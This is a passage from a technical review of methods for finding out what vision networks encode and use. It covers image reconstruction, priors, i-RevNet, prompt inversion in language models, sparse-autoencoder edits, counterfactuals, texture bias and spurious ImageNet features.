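Kamitani and Shirakawa use two sets of illustrative numbers to show how much depends on how people judge the pictures. Suppose that a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and one supplied by the prior does 90% of the time. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Now suppose that the judge has to pick the original out of 100 candidates. If the judge succeeds 90% of the time with a genuine reconstruction and 1% of the time with one from the prior, the ratio is 90.

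The wrong candidates have to be similar to the original. If only one of the 100 photographs shows a cow, a judge can match any picture of a cow to it, whatever the picture's background. A test of whether the representation encodes the background needs candidates that all show similar cows in different places.

### Different seeds and different priors

Drawing more samples with new random seeds shows how much the pictures vary under one prior. In the cow example, about 95% of the samples show grass however many seeds the investigator tries, so the investigator has to change the prior, for example by training a second sampler on equal numbers of cows on grass and on sand. If the layer holds only "cow", about half of the new sampler's pictures will show grass, whatever the background of the original photograph.

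Rathjens and colleagues trained several versions of each decoder with different settings and used the extra ones to check that their findings were not due to random variation. This check is sensible, but decoders trained on the same photographs can share tendencies, as their agreement on the colour of grass showed.

They also compared two kinds of decoder for the same layers. One produced the image directly from the representation. The other was a chain of smaller networks, each trained separately to undo one stage of the original network. For the second transformer stage of DETR, the direct decoder gave greyish pictures and the chain gave stronger colours. The direct decoder had the smaller pixel error, 0.064 against 0.094, but the chain did better on the automatic measures of content. An investigator who used only one of these decoders would be misled about how much colour the representation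 held.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search is a useful contrast to both because its prior contains nothing about cows or grass. If grass appears in its result as well as in a trained sampler's, the grass more likely came from the network. If grass appears only in the sampler's result, its source remains uncertain, because the search can miss faint traces.

Researchers can also keep the prior the same and change the network. Rombach and colleagues gave patches of pure texture to a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The samples were complete images of the class the texture came from. The patches contained no complete objects, so the sampler must have supplied the overall shapes, but it could only have got the class from the representation. They compared this network with a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in other styles, which relied on shape instead. A difference between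 two networks is easier to trust than a single set of samples, provided both samplers learned from the same images.

### Comparison with an untrained network

Even when a picture faithfully shows what a representation holds, training may not be the reason the representation holds it. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) replaced all the parameters of VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, with random numbers. They then searched for pre-images, starting from noise and using no penalty to make the results look natural.

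The untrained network gave better reconstructions than the trained one. Its convolutional layers all gave almost photographic pictures, and even its first two fully connected layers gave rough outlines. With the trained network, the search rarely recovered even the outlines from the last pooling layer, just before the fully connected ones. At one late convolutional layer, 100 steps of the search on the untrained network gave a better picture than 2,000 steps on the trained one.

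For each layer of the random network in the main experiment, the researchers tried several sets of random parameters and kept the one that best reconstructed a photograph of a monkey. This selection made the results more stable, but it does not explain why the random network had lower reconstruction errors than the trained network, because a network with purely random parameters did too.

An untrained convolutional network can thus preserve most of an image through many layers. Glasses in a reconstruction from a trained face recognition network are therefore not enough to show that training taught the network to keep them. An investigator can also invert an untrained copy and compare how well glasses, earrings, hats and backgrounds survive in each network. If training removes most of these details but leaves the glasses, it has probably treated glasses differently. If all of them fade equally,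 the glasses may just be left over from the input. If the investigator uses a trained decoder or sampler, a separate one has to be trained on the untrained network's representations of the same photographs, so that both sets of reconstructions have a similar prior.

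## Does the network use what its representation holds?

A representation can hold a detail that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose two classifiers share a layer that represents an image as two numbers, s for the object's shape and g for the background. Classifier A computes its score as s, and classifier B as 0.7s + 0.3g. An image reconstructed from this layer depends only on s and g, so it shows the background equally clearly for both classifiers and can't distinguish them. But an intervention that raises g by 1 inside the network can distinguish them, because it leaves A's score unchanged and adds 0.3 to B's.

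### A network that discards nothing

Many researchers believed that image classifiers work well because they gradually discard irrelevant information. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this by building a classifier that keeps everything until its last step. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = b

b′ = a + F(b)

Here F is an ordinary stack of convolutions. To undo the block, a program sets b = a′ and a = b′ − F(a′), without inverting F. If a = 3, b = 5 and F squares its input, the block outputs 5 and 28, and subtracting 5² from 28 gives back 3. Ordinary networks also lose information when they shrink their feature maps. i-RevNet instead moves the values at neighbouring positions into separate, smaller maps, which keeps every value. It averages over all positions and computes the class scores only after the last block.

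| Network | Parameters | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 26 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, larger version | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, smaller version | 29 million | 26.7% |

Keeping all the information in the input therefore lowered accuracy by two percentage points in a network of similar size, but did not lower it in a much larger one. Running the smaller version backwards from its last block recovered ImageNet photographs with an average error of about three parts in a million. It recovered images of pure noise almost as precisely, although noise does not help the network recognise anything.

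Faces reconstructed from each layer of such a network would show the glasses at every depth, along with every earring and freckle. The glasses were more suspicious in FaceNet because they still appeared in reconstructions from layers where the pose of the head had been lost.

i-RevNet reorganises information instead of deleting it. Jacobsen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its representations at successive depths, and their accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose steadily, as it did for a ResNet. They also measured how strongly the final representation responds to small changes in a typical photograph. Out of about 150,000 independent directions of change, 10,000 accounted for 97% of the response. The representation thus barely reacts to most changes, although it still contains enough to recover them exactly. A search for a pre-image would probably miss these faint traces, which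 would make the network seem to have discarded the information.

### Recovering a prompt exactly

Language models keep all of their input without being specially designed to. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, no two different prompts produce the same representation at the last token if the parameters start at random values and ordinary gradient descent then trains them for a finite number of steps. The proof covers the standard design of models that predict the next token, provided that their operations are smooth.

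For two prompts p and q, the proof considers the squared distance between their representations as a function of the model's parameters θ:

d(θ) = ‖r(p; θ) − r(q; θ)‖²

The model is composed of real-analytic functions, a kind of smooth function, so d is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set that random parameters have zero probability of falling in. The researchers rule out the first case by describing parameters that give the prompts different representations, for instance by having one part of the model copy the first differing token into the last position. They also show that a training step cannot collapse the range of possible parameters onto the zero-probability set.

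The researchers then made about five billion comparisons among 100,000 real prompts and found no collisions in any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest representations were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

A program can recover a prompt from the network's internal representations. The representation at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so the program tries candidates for the first token until one produces the matching representation, then does the same for each later token. Given GPT-2 Small's representations of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour per prompt.

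This program needs the representations at all positions in a layer. The last token's representation is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for using it alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

The theorem holds for an untrained model with random parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from internal representations to the model's output probabilities. Every token of the prompt is therefore encoded throughout such a model, whether or not the model is biased, so even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt doesn't show which parts the model uses.

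Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason when a probe or an inversion method fails on a language model. But their theorem guarantees only that different inputs have different representations, however slight the difference. Huang and colleagues' InversionView is more informative about what a model emphasises, because it ignores very small differences that fall within its tolerance. It is not yet known whether a similar theorem holds for vision transformers.

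### How much noise a representation can withstand

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, measured how far they could disturb a representation before they lost the input. They added random noise to a layer's representation of an image and then searched for the image that best matched the noisy version. For distance they used one minus the correlation, so 0 means the same pattern and 1 means no relation. An image's representation size is the largest disturbance from which the search still recovers almost the same image:

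size(x) = max distance(h, Φ(x)), over all disturbed representations h that still give back x

In practice, "give back x" meant that the recovered image was within a distance of 0.1 from the original.

In the lower layers of VGG19, images survived disturbances of up to 0.7, at which point the noisy representation had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original. This is possible because the layers contain far more numbers than are needed to describe an image. If 1,000 units carried the same brightness value with independent errors, their average would be about 30 times as precise as any one of them. The lower layers of BERT, a language model, tolerated similar disturbances, but GPT-2 was much less robust.

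Images that VGG19 classified correctly had larger sizes than those it misclassified, especially in the later layers. This comparison used only eight images of each kind. Images of pure noise had a size of zero at every layer, but this may be partly because the search used a prior that suppresses fine detail.

Their definition also allows the recovered information to be a single property instead of the whole image. An investigator could measure how much noise it takes before a person's glasses can no longer be recovered, and compare this with earrings or the background. This would rank the properties even in a network that encodes everything. But the ranking wouldn't show which properties the network uses, because thousands of units could redundantly encode the background while the later layers give them all zero weight.

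### One representation, two classifiers

Retraining only the last layer of a classifier shows how much the information a network encodes can differ from the information it uses. In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds, where the background usually predicts the type of bird. They then froze everything except the last layer, which computes the class scores from the representation, and retrained that layer with a method that emphasises difficult images.

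| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Blond hair in CelebA | 30.6% | 89.2% | 95.8% | 90.6% |

Retraining did not change the representation of any image, so any decoder or sampler would have produced the same pictures for both classifiers. An investigator who saw water in those pictures would have had equal reason to suspect both classifiers of relying on the background, even though the retrained one relied on it much less.

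### Changing one feature of a representation

To intervene on a property, an investigator has to find the part of the representation that corresponds to it. A single unit often responds to several things, so researchers increasingly use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder turns a representation h into a longer list of feature activations a, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the representation from them:

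h ≈ Wa + c

Here c is a constant. Each column wₖ of the matrix W is the direction in which feature k moves the representation. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property.

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, but this fails when properties occur together. A feature that activates on the pale tails of flying birds might represent the tail's colour, the tail's pose or that the bird is in flight.

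Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by changing the feature and rebuilding the image. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on the patch tokens of two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP2. On average, about 32 features were active in a patch. To edit feature k, their program computes

h′ = h + (γ − 1) aₖ wₖ

A γ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. For example, if h = (4, 2), aₖ = 3 and wₖ = (1, 0), removing the feature gives (1, 2) and doubling it gives (7, 2). The program adds this change to the original representation instead of using the autoencoder's reconstruction, because the reconstruction would introduce errors unrelated to the edit. It edits only the patches where the feature is most active, passes all the tokens through the transformer's last block, and uses a separate decoder to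 turn the result into an image.

Increasing the bird feature's activation turned the tail white, which suggests that the feature responds to colour rather than pose or flight. But some of the change could come from the photographs the decoder was trained on, as with any trained decoder.

#### Predicting when a feature is active

To test whether these edited images help explain a feature, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features for each of eight combinations of image collection and transformer. For every feature, they found five pairs of photographs that were similar overall but activated the feature very differently. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received example images for the feature and predicted which photograph in each pair activated it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the results for DINOv3 on three of the collections.

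| Examples given to the language model | NABirds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| High activation, plus edited images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| High and low activation | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| High and low activation, plus edited images | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding edited images to the examples of high and low activation improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. A drop that small could be chance, but the edited images lowered accuracy on the same photographs by 3.3 points when the low-activation examples were left out. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are broader, which makes the right photograph easier to pick without edited images, but this explains only why the edits helped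 less on ImageNet, not why they lowered accuracy.

Ordinary photographs with low activation helped more than the edits, adding 6.7 points for NABirds. They are also much easier to obtain, so it makes sense to look at them first.

#### From patches to the whole image

Classifiers often use only the image-level token, which the decoder cannot draw. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a second sparse autoencoder on that token, then used gradients to score how strongly each patch feature affects each image-level feature. Changing the highest-scoring patch features moved the image-level feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features. The edits to the highest-scoring features were also larger, but their effect was still almost ten times as great relative to edit size.

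The patch feature with the highest score in all three cases that Gu and colleagues illustrate was more active on the background than on the bird. They interpret it as a signal of where the object is, because it is active everywhere else. A feature that responds to the background therefore does not necessarily show that the network relies on grass or water.

When the researchers passed the edited images back through the transformer, the chosen feature had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time for patch features, compared with 87% for image-level features.

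Strong interventions can also produce representations that no image would. In one test, the researchers edited the patch tokens directly along the gradient, which raised an image-level feature by 342 inside the network. When they rebuilt the image and ran it through the network again, the feature was 18 lower than before the edit. An edit of the same size that combined 128 patch features raised the feature by 91 inside the network and by 32 after rebuilding. A large effect inside a network may therefore be weak evidence of how the network treats real photographs, and checking that the rebuilt image has the same effect is safer.

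Gu and colleagues did not measure how their edits changed a classifier's decisions. Their method helps identify what property a feature represents, but an investigator would still have to change that feature in the network being investigated and check whether its answer changes. If removing one feature leaves the answer the same, that is weak evidence that the network does not use the property, because other features may carry the same information.

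### Working backwards through one photograph

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, objects to searching for pre-images at all, partly because the result depends on the starting point and the penalties. The search also computes its gradients at its own candidate images, which the network may process differently from the photograph that produced the representation. In Shu's view, the result doesn't show what the chosen features picked out in that photograph.

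Shu's method keeps the photograph and works backwards from the chosen features, one stage of the network at a time. Ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, follows the right connections but does not return the earlier values. Suppose that a stage multiplies its input by 3, so that 2 becomes 6. Backpropagation multiplies by 3 again and gives 18, when the answer should be 2. Shu therefore fits a correction for each stage, usually on about 4,000 photographs. For a stage with a single number, the correction multiplies the backpropagated signal r by

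G = E[hr] / E[r²]

where h is the true earlier value. In the example r is always 9h, so G is 1/9, and 18 becomes 2. Real stages need matrices and a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A second correction passes the estimate forward again and uses the remaining mismatch to improve it.

Once the corrections are ready, the method takes 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 24 seconds for a 2,000-step search. In a test on ResNet18, a small convolutional network, the method's pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the original photographs, while those from the search scored 0.04.

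This resemblance is weak evidence about the chosen features. Shu took the features from one photograph and the gradients from another. The resulting picture had a similarity of 0.94 to the photograph that supplied the gradients and 0.03 to the one that supplied the features. Glasses could therefore appear in a picture because the person in the photograph wore them, even if the features contained no information about glasses.

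Different groups of features gave different pictures, and setting them all to zero gave a blank one, so the features do have some influence. Shu also states that the method does not measure success by similarity to the photograph. But to learn what a representation holds, an investigator is better off with a method that receives no other information about the photograph.

#### Removing the features that matter

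Shu tests whether a network uses its internal features by changing them, and does not treat the pictures as evidence of use. The test covered 48 settings, combining three networks, four depths and groups of 1, 4, 8 or 16 channels (feature maps, or their equivalent in a transformer). For each of 16 correctly classified bird photographs per network, Shu used activation and gradient to select the channels that seemed to contribute most to the network's preference for its answer. In all 48 settings, replacing these channels' values with averages from other photographs weakened that preference more than replacing random channels did. Setting the values to zero gave the same result.

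The test confirms that the selected channels affect the decision. It is weaker evidence for the pictures, because Shu selected the channels by their estimated effect on the decision, not by what the pictures show. To test a suspected bias, an investigator would have to select the channels whose pictures show the bias and compare their effect with that of random channels.

### Drawing the edits as images

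Rombach and colleagues chose in advance which attributes to swap when they tested FaceNet, but Yazdan Parast and colleagues base their interventions on the classifier's errors. Their program finds the validation images with the highest loss in each class, then adjusts the representations of some training images, without changing their labels, so that a last layer trained on the adjusted versions does better on those validation images.

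To find out what these adjustments changed, they repeated the experiment with CLIP and used a version of Stable Diffusion that generates images from CLIP representations. They generated an image from each representation before and after adjustment. The adjustments moved waterbirds from water to land and landbirds from land to water. In photographs of faces, they turned blond women into blond men, and men with other hair colours into women. The type of bird or the hair colour stayed the same while the spurious feature changed, so the adjustments supplied the combinations that were rare in training.

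The researchers did not tell the program to change backgrounds or gender, although they did use labels for these groups to choose its settings. The results come from a few published examples. To make the effect easier to see, the researchers had also strengthened the link between gender and hair colour, so that common combinations of the two outnumbered rare ones by 50 to 1.

#### Reversing the decision

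Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, edit a representation until the classifier's decision reverses. The result is a counterfactual, a version of the image that would have received a different answer. They first approximate the classifier by a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's representation z, with weights w, so that the sign of w·z gives the class. They also split the representation into components, either with the help of labels or by finding the directions in which images vary most. To reverse the decision by changing only component k, with direction vₖ, their program computes

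z′ = z − 2 (w·z / w·vₖ) vₖ

The new score is w·z − 2w·z = −w·z, the negative of the old one. A diffusion model then generates an image from the new representation, starting from a noise image that preserves the other details of the original photograph.

Suppose the representation consists of shape s = 1 and background g = 1, and the score is 0.7s + 0.3g = 1. To turn the score into −1, the program can lower the shape to −1.86 or the background to −5.67. Both edits reverse the decision, but the change in background is more than twice as large. If the background's weight were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the score would be 0.71, and turning it into −0.71 would require changing the background by 142. A large enough change to any component with a nonzero weight can reverse the decision, so a reversal alone does not show that the classifier relies on that component. The investigator also has to compare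 the size of the change with how much the component varies among real images.

Bender and Morik tested the method on artificial images in which a classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square. In 98% of the training images, background brightness predicted the answer. They counted a counterfactual as successful only if it also changed the decision of a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first. This excludes counterfactuals that work only by exploiting quirks of one network's parameters.

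| Method | Successful counterfactuals | Counterfactuals per second | Accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE, an earlier method based on gradients | 36.0% | 0.02 | 88.8% |
| New method, components from labels | 17.5% | 64 | 82.6% |
| New method, components without labels | 17.5% | 64 | 75.7% |

The last column gives the change in accuracy after retraining the classifier using the counterfactuals, as a share of the gap between its original accuracy and 100%. More than four in five of the new method's counterfactuals failed, but the rest were enough to remove most of the errors. The artificial images were an unusually easy case, though, because Bender and Morik replaced CLIP with a network trained to output exactly four properties, including the brightness of the background.

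## Did the dependence come from the training data?

A network may rely on the background of an image because of its training images, but its architecture, its training objective or the way a program prepared the images can also be responsible. Developers need to know the cause, since removing photographs will not fix a problem that comes from how the program crops them. The strongest evidence about the role of the data comes from training the same architecture on two collections that differ only in the suspected property, such as texture, which is the best-studied case.

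### One architecture, two versions of ImageNet

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and four convolutional networks. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people and 22.1% of the time for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

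The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps the outline of a cat but replaces its fur with brushstrokes unrelated to cats, so texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time. The architecture therefore does not force a network to rely on texture.

Another test showed how well a network can classify ordinary ImageNet photographs from small details alone. A network that could only use patches 9 pixels wide had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of these photographs. When the researchers trained and tested it on repainted photographs, the figure was 10.0%.

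Rombach and colleagues used these same trained parameters for the two networks they compared using texture patches. Only the network trained on ordinary photographs produced samples that turned the patches into objects of the matching class. Only the other network's samples showed the right class for repainted photographs, while both networks' samples did for ordinary ones.

The two sets of samples differ as expected from the change in training data. The samples show that the first network can identify a class from texture alone. But because a texture patch contains no competing shape, they don't show whether the network relies more on texture than on shape when both are present. Rombach and colleagues also give only a few examples of the difference and do not measure how often it occurs.

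### The effect of cropping

Ordinary photographs contain useful shapes as well as useful textures, so the repainting experiment doesn't show why the first network preferred texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first checked whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn. They used large letters made of small copies of another letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letters than the small ones.

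Programs that prepare photographs for training often cut a random rectangle from each one, covering 8% to 100% of the image, and enlarge it. A small rectangle may contain a patch of an elephant's skin but not its outline, which makes texture the more dependable clue. When the researchers used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's share of shape choices rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Further changes added to the effect. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

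| Preparation of the images | Shape choices | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

All five networks learned from the same photographs. Different architectures and training objectives had smaller effects, and none of those tested led a network to choose shape more than half the time.

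Hermann and colleagues attribute texture bias mainly to the data, meaning the cropped images the network receives. A developer who examined only the stored photographs would miss part of the cause. An investigator comparing two training sets therefore has to prepare both the same way.

They also found that the later layers contained more information about shape than the networks' answers reflected. So a network may have based its decision on texture even if the reconstruction has a clear outline.

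### Do current networks still prefer texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the conflicting images have the foreign texture in the background as well as on the object, which gives texture an advantage. The human participants also chose their answers from icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

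Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of creating conflicts. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, and smoothed surfaces to reduce texture. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the unchanged ones.

| Viewer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 pieces | Shuffled, 6 by 6 pieces | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
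| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer training procedure | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shapes, such as an eye or a wheel, rather than texture. However, shuffling was a stronger change than smoothing. By their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. The comparison between networks is more reliable, because all the networks in a column were given the same change. In that comparison, a newer training procedure made the same architecture far less vulnerable to shuffling.

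*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the conflicting images are hard to recognise. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, convolutional networks correctly named the shape in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. A score based on the ratio of the two does not reflect this difficulty, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

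The replacement test uses clearer images, with ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten by texture. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older test. Versions of CLIP and DINOv2 preferred shape. But the new test measures how well a network recognises pure shape and pure texture, so it can't fully replace a test of which one the network relies on when they conflict.

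*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the foreign texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did. Part of the rise from 22% to 81% in the repainting experiment may therefore reflect a weaker response to background texture rather than better use of shape.

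Texture bias still appears in newer experiments. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks mostly followed texture on a set of small images whose shape and texture conflicted, and that using language during training shifted them towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that a training regime modelled on human visual development also shifted networks towards shape, compared with training on the same image collections without it. Current networks may not all prefer texture, but the preference can still arise, and the data are only one of the things that affect it.

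### Counting how often a property accompanies a label

Training a large network twice takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to look for the suspected property in the training images first. Choi and Lim (2025) report in *ConceptScope* that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater.

A count like this needs a comparison with the other classes. Suppose that one photograph in 1,000 shows a leatherback and that 2% of the other photographs show a beach. The share of leatherbacks among beach photographs is then

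0.001 × 0.75 / (0.001 × 0.75 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 3.6%

A beach therefore makes the label "leatherback" 36 times as likely. If 75% of the other photographs also showed beaches, a beach would provide no information about the label.

Choi and Lim's program automates much of this counting. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's representations into concepts, then measures how strongly each concept is active in each class. To test whether a concept belongs to the class, the program covers the part of the image that shows the concept and measures how much CLIP's match between the image and the class name weakens. It also runs CLIP on that part alone. The program treats concepts that matter little in these tests as context, and labels those that are unusually active as biases.

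The method found an average of 2.45 such biases per class. Those in ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of scenes, included necklaces on mannequins, East Asian settings for bridegrooms, and New York City for ice rinks. On test collections with known biases, the method correctly identified backgrounds as the bias in Waterbirds and outperformed three earlier methods on NICO++, which is harder.

There are two reasons to check the program's results by hand. First, CLIP may itself associate turtles with beaches. Covering the beach would then lower the match, and the program could classify the beach as part of the turtle. Second, the program compares a concept's strength with that of other concepts in the same class, not with that of the same concept in other classes. It could therefore count something common across classes, such as sky, as a bias.

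Choi and Lim also tested 34 networks trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest on images where both the object and its usual surroundings were prominent, lower where the surroundings were weak, and lower still where the object was weak. This pattern connects the counts with the networks' errors, but does not by itself show that the counts caused them.

Vitry and colleagues start from the network instead, examining how its concepts would change if a small training step corrected a mistake. For example, correcting a missed waterbird might strengthen the concept "water", while correcting a landbird wrongly called a waterbird might weaken it. Concepts that define the class show much less of this asymmetry. A concept that stands out in both the network's errors and the training counts is a better candidate for a learned dataset bias than one that stands out in only one.

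### Asking people about 1,160 features

Investigators can count the training images that have a property only if they can name the property. If they have only a suspicious unit, they can instead retrieve the training images that activate it most. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) did this for 232 ImageNet classes.

They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose second-to-last layer has 2,048 features. To find the features that matter most for class i, they multiplied each feature's average activation r̄ⱼ by its weight in the class score:

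importance of feature j = r̄ⱼ × wᵢⱼ

A feature with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the score. The researchers kept the five most important features of each class, which gave 232 × 5 = 1,160 features to judge.

For every feature, crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most among those the network assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps of the active regions, and versions of the images altered to activate the feature more strongly. The workers were given the name and definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs. They had to say whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and give a reason.

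Five workers judged each feature by majority vote. They found 160 spurious features across 93 classes, or 14% of the total. This percentage is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole, because the researchers chose classes for their very high or very low accuracy.

To extend the judgements to more photographs, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images in the class that activated each feature most strongly. In a second study, workers compared the five of these images with the highest activation to the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, a majority of workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both groups.

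The researchers then added noise to the marked regions and tested an ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy on drakes (male ducks) was 95.4% on unchanged images. Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered it by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. This is evidence that the ResNet-50 used the spurious regions, even though a different network had supplied the features.

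Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss properties that have no particular place in the image, such as a person's gender, because a heatmap can't mark them separately. Scanner grain would probably cause the same problem, because if it covers the lungs, workers may well conclude that the network is using the right object.

Showing the images that activate a feature least can help. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) did this for a hair-colour classifier and found features that focused on faces instead of hair. The people in the most and least activating images differed in skin colour, which suggested a racial bias that heatmaps alone would not have revealed.

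### Sorting images by their spurious features

Wang and colleagues extended the judgements to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature, they classified 630 as spurious, in 357 classes. They then sorted each class by how strongly its spurious features appeared:

spuriosity of x = average over spurious features i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is the feature's activation for image x, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. If the water feature for otters has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 3 gives a spuriosity of 2 and an activation of 1 gives −2. Ranking the images by spuriosity puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other.

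The researchers compared accuracy on the ten validation images in each class that scored highest for the spurious features and the ten that scored lowest. All 89 networks were less accurate when the features were absent, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. Classes with large accuracy gaps in one network tended to have large gaps in the others, with an average correlation of 0.69. The gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between networks.

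Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data matter far more than the training method. The result fits that explanation, since most of the networks learned from ImageNet. But the correlation alone cannot establish that the training data are the cause, because all the networks were also tested on the same photographs, and an otter on land might be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

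Changing the data gives better evidence. For five networks, the researchers retrained only the last layer on the 100 lowest-spuriosity training images from each of the 357 classes. This reduced the gap to below five percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by one to three points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, so the choice of images mattered, not just the extra training. The earlier layers were unchanged, so the experiment shows that data can alter how much the last layer relies on a feature, but it doesn't explain why the feature was in the representation.

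### Removing the suspect images

In a collection of skin photographs, coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign lesions. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) looked for these patches with a model that describes images in words, using descriptions such as "green circular patch". They removed the images the model flagged and retrained a simple classifier on the rest.

To test the result, the researchers inserted a patch into photographs of malignant lesions that the classifier had got right. The patch caused errors in 74.9% of these photographs before the images were removed from the training data, and in 59.9% afterwards. This is good evidence that the removed images contributed to the fault, but most of the errors remained.

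One reason may be that the filter caught only 83.4% of the images with patches. Another is that a classifier trained on almost no images with patches has little opportunity to learn to ignore them, like a face recognition network trained on few faces with glasses. Adding images of malignant lesions with patches to the training data would directly teach the classifier to ignore the patches.

### When is a property spurious?

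Neither counts nor retraining can show whether a network should use a property, because that depends on the class. Flowers are spurious for a monarch butterfly, which is just usually surrounded by them, and water is spurious for an otter, yet these same properties are essential to the daisy and lakeshore classes. Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of their spurious features were proper features of some other class.

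Singla and Feizi's workers judged a feature spurious if it was not part of the main object. For the class "space bar", they judged all five features spurious. But a space bar is a plain strip of plastic, and people recognise it largely by the keys around it. Using the neighbouring keys is sensible if a network has to find space bars on complete keyboards, but it is a fault if the network has to sort loose keys in a factory.

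Keyboards and monitors are a similar case. They will go on appearing together in most offices, so a program that tags office photographs may benefit from associating them, but a program that counts monitors in a warehouse would miss the ones without keyboards. Likewise, associating huskies with snow may do no harm in a search for pictures of sled teams, but it could make a program that identifies breeds at an animal shelter fail.

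Some apparent errors come from the labels. ImageNet allows only one label per image, so if a photograph shows both a monitor and a keyboard, a network marked wrong may have correctly named the other object. For 15.7% of the classes that Wang and colleagues studied, networks did worse when the spurious features were present. In the five most extreme of these classes, 80% of the validation images with the highest spuriosity contained objects from several classes, compared with 14% of validation images overall.

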